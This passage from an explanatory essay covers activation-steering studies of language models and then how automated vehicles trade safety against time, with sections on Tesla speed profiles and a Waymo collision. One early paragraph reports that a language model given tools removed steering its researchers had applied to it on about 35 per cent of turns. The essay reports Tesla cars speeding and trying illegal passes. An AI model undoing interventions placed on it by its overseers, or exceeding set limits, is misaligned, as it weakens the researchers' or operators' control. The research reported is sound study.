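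The effect was robust in five of the seven models. Qwen3-32B showed it only when asked what to avoid, and Gemma-3-27B tended to avoid any steered zone, regardless of the steering direction. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them, the models' own choices shifted just as much in the three models they tested. The pattern seems to become a value of the place rather than a record of the model's own good or bad experience there.

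They also ran the experiment on versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of its training. The pattern for valence was almost the same at every stage, but in the earliest version, which had only been trained to predict text, choices hardly depended on it. The dependence was still small after training on examples of good answers, and grew close to its full size after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The early model therefore resembles Davidson's agent, because it represented good and bad and made choices, but mostly did not base its choices on that representation.

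In a last experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use tools to remove or apply its own steering. It removed the full unpleasant pattern on about 35 per cent of its turns, a half-strength version on 21 per cent, and random patterns on about 7 per cent. It did not apply the pleasant pattern significantly more often than it tried the tool when unsteered. In one turn, it removed the steering and also wrote that it had no personal experiences. Berg and Kaiser do not conclude from these results that the model feels anything.

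### What steering can establish

If steering along a direction changes a choice and comparable random directions do not, the model's choices are sensitive to activity along that direction. This does not show that such activity normally decides them. Similarly, wine makes some drivers go faster, but alcohol does not determine how fast sober drivers go. Che and Wu accept that they have not identified the mechanism the model itself uses. To identify it, researchers would have to remove whatever activity arises along the direction in an ordinary conflict, without reducing the quality of the text, and find that the choice changes. If the choice did not change, the result would still be ambiguous, for the same reason as with the low fuel.

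None of these studies combined a real conflict with a clean control. Che and Wu's model had to give up one value for another, but steering could also change its words. Berg and Kaiser kept the words fixed, but their model had no reason to avoid the pleasant zone. Their method would also work for a real conflict. In every run, a model could read the same descriptions of a safe, slow trip and a fast, risky one. Steering for safety would be applied only while the model reads, and it would then choose with the steering off.

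Varying the minutes saved and the risks would show what the steering had changed. Suppose the model normally accepts an extra risk of 1 in 10 million only if it saves at least 3 minutes. If steering raises the weight on safety, the minutes required should rise at every level of risk. If they rise from 3 to 4 per 1 in 10 million, for example, the model will now refuse an extra risk of 2 in 10 million to save 7 minutes but still accept it to save 10. If steering tightens a limit on risk instead, the model will refuse the riskier trip however much time it saves. If steering has only made the model avoid anything fast, it will choose the side street over the town road, even though the side street is both slower and more dangerous.

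## How automated vehicles are made to trade safety against time

Engineers who build an automated vehicle can choose how much weight it gives to safety, whereas researchers have to infer a driver's weight from her speeds and a language model's from its answers or activations. Engineers can also set fixed limits or train the vehicle on examples of driving instead of using weights. Their choice of method affects who can find out how much risk the vehicle will take to save a minute.

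### Weights, limits and training

The planning software in an automated vehicle typically generates several paths for the next few seconds and picks one. With a weighted cost, it adds up weighted penalties for things such as delay, harsh braking and closeness to other road users, and takes the path with the lowest total. With fixed limits, such as never crossing a solid line, it first discards every path that breaks one. (Rulebooks add an order of priority for cases in which every path breaks a rule.)

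When engineers train a vehicle, they adjust a large network of numbers until the vehicle drives the way they want. They influence the trade-off by choosing the examples and rewards, but no single number in the network sets how much safety the vehicle will give up to save a minute, so even they have to test it to find out. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is a method for testing models that make driving decisions from images and text. It adds human reasons, such as obeying the law or saving time, to a model's instructions and measures how they influence the decision.

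| | Where the trade-off sits | How someone can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost | Weights and scoring formulas | Read the code, or infer a range of weights from the paths taken |
| Fixed limits | The limits themselves | Read them, or watch for a breach |
| Training | Examples, rewards and the resulting network | Test the vehicle in many situations |

One vehicle can combine all three, for instance if a trained network proposes paths and a fixed limit rules some of them out.

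### Passing a cyclist

A Tesla running an early version of its driving software once stayed behind a slow cyclist because double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, while a human driver overtook illegally. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar case. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

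Each path gets a score from 0 to 1 on behalf of three people. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver doesn't want to wait, and the cyclist wants room and dislikes being followed for long. The total is a weighted sum, in which a high score is good:

$$S = w_P F_P + w_D F_D + w_C F_C$$

Each $F$ is one person's score averaged over the whole path. At any moment, the score is 1 if $x$ is zero and otherwise falls as $e^{-0.2x}$. For the policymaker, $x$ is how many metres the car is over the line; for the driver, how many seconds the wait has lasted beyond what the driver is willing to wait; and for the cyclist, how many metres the gap falls short of what the cyclist wants.

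Suppose the cyclist wants 2 metres, and the driver's patience has just run out. The small gap is 0.5 metres and puts the car 0.25 metres over the line, and each further metre of gap puts it a metre further over. If the car stays behind, the driver's score falls from 0.82 after one second to 0.14 after ten, an average of 0.39. To keep the sums short, the distances stay constant while the car passes, the driver is content as soon as it starts to pass, and the cyclist doesn't mind being followed. (The distances are invented, but the 0.2 is from the study.)

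| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap (0.5 m) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.74 | **0.897** | 0.882 | 0.935 |
| Medium gap (1 m) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.893 | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| Large gap (1.5 m) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.895 | **0.896** | 0.814 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.797 | 0.817 | **0.939** |

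The published simulation gives the same pattern. With equal weights, passing with the small gap ranks first and staying behind the bicycle ranks last. The car passes with the large gap when the cyclist is given more weight, and stays behind when the policymaker is. Small shifts in the weights can change the path abruptly. In the example, raising the cyclist's weight from 0.33 to 0.35 and lowering the policymaker's by the same amount moves the car a metre further from the bicycle.

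The trade-off depends on how fast each score falls as well as on the weights. Because all three scores fall at the same rate of 0.2, a second of waiting beyond the driver's patience counts as much as a metre missing from the cyclist's gap. If the cyclist's rate were 0.4, the vehicle would choose the large gap with equal weights. An inspector who saw only the weights would miss this change.

A weighted sum also sets no minimum for any one goal. Suppose the software considered a fifth path that left the cyclist only 25 centimetres. The car would stay in its lane, the scores would be 1.00, 1.00 and 0.70, and with equal weights this path would beat the other four. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs to set a minimum gap as well as the weights.

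Suryana and colleagues include a safeguard against neglecting anyone, a "balance function" that multiplies the total by 1 when the weights are equal and by 0 when somebody has no weight. For any given set of weights, it multiplies every path's total by the same number, so it penalises the designer's choice of weights without changing which path the car chooses.

They suggest that regulators could use their scoring to assess a car before approving it, without seeing the manufacturer's code. Regulators could also use it to work backwards from a path to the weights that would have selected it, though, as with human drivers at junctions, this gives only a range of possible weights. They would have to assume that the scoring formulas describe what the car's own software responds to. The paper also acknowledges that a police officer may not see crossing a line as a matter of degree.

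The scoring could instead supervise a car that follows fixed rules. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a car without the supervisor stays behind the cyclist, and its scores for the driver and the cyclist decline. With a supervisor that can call for a new plan, it briefly breaks the lane rule to overtake and finishes in 18 seconds.

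### What experts think the car should do

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed a similar scene to 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The passenger will reach the office in 20 minutes, on time for an important meeting, if the car keeps up its speed. The car then comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast, on a road with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane.

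The researchers asked experts what would happen next and why, and some also said what should happen. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety, but only one of them, a specialist in automated driving law, said it *should* stay behind. Several thought it should cross the lines, because a car that crawls behind a bicycle holds up traffic, makes the cyclist nervous and annoys its passenger. Five expected the human to take over and overtake. If they are right, a strict limit in the software mainly affects how long the human waits before crossing the lines.

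The researchers conclude from the interviews that safety comes first, that efficiency and comfort are secondary, and that traffic law is conditional. Safety can't have strict priority, though, because, as one of the experts pointed out, prioritising zero risk could mean no movement at all. A driver with strict priorities ended up staying at home for the same reason. Putting safety first therefore has to mean setting a limit on risk or giving safety a large weight, and the interviews don't establish what that limit or weight should be.

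Putting safety first does not determine which path the vehicle should take either. One expert saw safety as a reason to stay behind, because overtaking is risky, while another saw it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts the traffic around it. The order of priority is also the researchers' interpretation of which reasons came up and how the experts talked about them. Eighteen experts took part, about half of those invited, so the study is better evidence of which considerations matter than of how much each should count.

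### Stating how often a value must win

If safety sometimes gives way to punctuality, an outsider needs a way to tell a reasonable compromise from a disregard for safety. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) ask how often a vehicle may disregard a value and still count as upholding it. They propose that designers state how often, or under which conditions, each value must prevail. In their example, environmental concerns take priority over efficiency for more than half the distance travelled.

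Designers would turn values into prioritized goals, then turn those goals into rules and constraints on the planning software. They would also define when the vehicle may apply its priorities and when it must hand over control. To find out what people care about, Rakow and colleagues suggest starting with a model of the vehicle that gives a value little protection. For example, if the concern is that cars intimidate cyclists by passing too close, a simulation searches for cases where a legal pass still causes discomfort. Designers show those cases to cyclists, who might mention noise or splashing water, and use their responses to revise the model.

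Anyone with the driving logs can check a stated frequency without knowing how much risk the car accepts to save a minute. But a frequency ignores how much is at stake each time. Suppose safety must take priority over speed for 90 per cent of a 20 km trip, with 18 km on empty motorway and 2 km past schools. A car could satisfy this by driving gently on the motorway and fast past the schools. A condition such as "always near a school" would prevent that, and would in effect be a limit. Rakow and colleagues regard the precise definition of upholding a value as an open question.

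### Tesla's speed profiles

In October 2025 Tesla added a speed profile called Mad Max to Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. Tesla claimed that the profile offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the one called Hurry, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. The company also shared a social media post recommending it: "If you are running late, this is the mode for you", according to Shepardson's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*.

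Reports soon followed that cars in Mad Max mode were exceeding speed limits and rolling through stop signs. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information and said that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD and was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures are for FSD in general, so they don't show how dangerous Mad Max is.

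Tesla owners used to be able to set a maximum speed for Full Self-Driving (FSD). Version 14 replaced that setting with five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, which also affect how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, reported in August 2026 that Tesla had no plans to restore the old setting. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, reportedly called it an "anti-pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it prevents. Tesla says it wants FSD to learn to fit the preferences of the people in the car. TechRadar, in *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*, suggests that Tesla is also responding to the frustration many drivers feel when a car sticks rigidly to the speed limit and fails to keep up with traffic.

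Many owners think a profile should control driving style and leave the speed to them. According to IT之家, software updates can change what a profile does, sometimes drastically. Some owners find the Standard profile too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. An unsuitable speed is a common reason for taking over. The owner also pays any speeding fine. TechRadar reports that police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a driver at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone (103 and 72 km/h). The driver said the car had been driving, and the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible. A journalist got a ticket after a car in the Standard profile reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

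The owner sets a maximum speed and can read it off the screen, whereas a profile such as Hurry names a trade-off that Tesla shapes through training. Tesla is right that one number expresses a driver's wishes badly. She may be happy to go 10 km/h over the limit on a motorway but not at all outside a school, and a trained system could in principle learn this. But she can't check in advance what Hurry will do on a given road, and after an update she has to find out again. Tesla could offer both, with the maximum speed capping the trained system's speed. At present, Tesla largely decides how much risk the car takes to save time, while the driver is responsible for the result.

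In a Belgian car magazine's test, Tesla's FSD drove at up to 50 km/h in an empty 30 km/h zone, according to *Komentar bivšega ministra Turka mnoge presenetil* in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. Driving 500 metres at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves 24 seconds. Žiga Turk, a former Slovenian minister, argued that if the car had caused no accident, it might as well go faster in such zones. Others replied that the limit applies on an empty road too, or that the driver could have slowed the car down. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) adds that the system tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal, although the earlier version had stayed behind one. The roads and software differed, so this is only an anecdote, but a trained trade-off can change in this way without anyone announcing that safety and time are now weighted differently.

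### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving empty in a 25 mph (40 km/h) zone. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly in front of it. She reported minor injuries.

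In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that its car detected a child near a Santa Monica elementary school as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 and 10 km/h) before hitting her. The company's statement, which the Los Angeles Times quotes in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), cites its own peer-reviewed model. According to the model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so by that estimate the human's car would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

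This comparison is about braking. It puts the human in "this same situation", presumably at 17 mph, so it doesn't show that 17 mph was a sensible speed. NHTSA's notice opening an investigation (2026) mentions that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful human who noticed all this might have been driving more slowly. In Waymo's favour, its car was well below 25 mph, and a car that slowed to walking pace beside every parked vehicle would come close to the expert's zero risk and no movement. *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid*, in The Autopian, asks whether it is reasonable to expect an automated vehicle to avoid accidents that a human would probably have had.

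By a rough calculation, the car would have stopped before it reached her if it had approached at just under 16 mph instead of 17 and braked equally hard over the same distance. Braking with a given force over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. Driving the previous 100 metres at 16 mph instead of 17 would have taken less than a second longer. This is hindsight, however, because the software could not know when a child would appear. The car would have had to go slower still to allow for a child stepping out closer to it, and at 10 mph those 100 metres take nine seconds longer than at 17. The delay would not have made anyone in the car late, but it would have affected the traffic behind and perhaps the next customer.

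Waymo's statement explains why the car braked, but not why it was travelling at 17 mph. That speed could have come from a weight on delay, a fixed limit for school zones, or a habit learned from human driving. The software may also have failed to account for the possibility of a child hidden behind the queue. In that case, the car would not have slowed however heavily the software weighted children's safety. The NTSB was still investigating in March 2026.

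Another Waymo case shows that a car can have the right priority and still do the wrong thing. Land Line reports that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. The mistake was about the facts, so a stricter rule about school buses would not have helped. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses.

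### Explaining a car by its goals

People readily explain a car's behaviour by what it wants, whether or not they know anything about its software. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short videos of driving scenes, such as a car that turns a corner and stops for pedestrians. The participants answered questions that asked for different kinds of explanation:

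- by goals, as in "to maintain the safety of the pedestrians";
- by influences, as in "because two pedestrians were waiting";
- by what would have changed the car's behaviour, as in "without the pedestrians, it would have sped up".

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations. They found explanations by goals and by influences about equally good, and both slightly better than the third kind. Whatever the original question, the best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. This also best predicted whether people thought the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. The researchers had told half of the writers that the car was self-driving, but this made no significant difference to the ratings. Even when the researchers asked only for a description of what the car did, 38 per cent of the answers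 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let".

The results may help a company write explanations that its customers like, but, as with the coffee-fetching agent, those explanations may be wrong. The videos were animations, so no planning software was weighing the pedestrians' safety against the car's progress, but people still cited the car's goals. "It stopped to protect the pedestrians" is equally satisfying whether a car gives safety a large weight, follows a fixed rule about crossings or has been trained to stop there.
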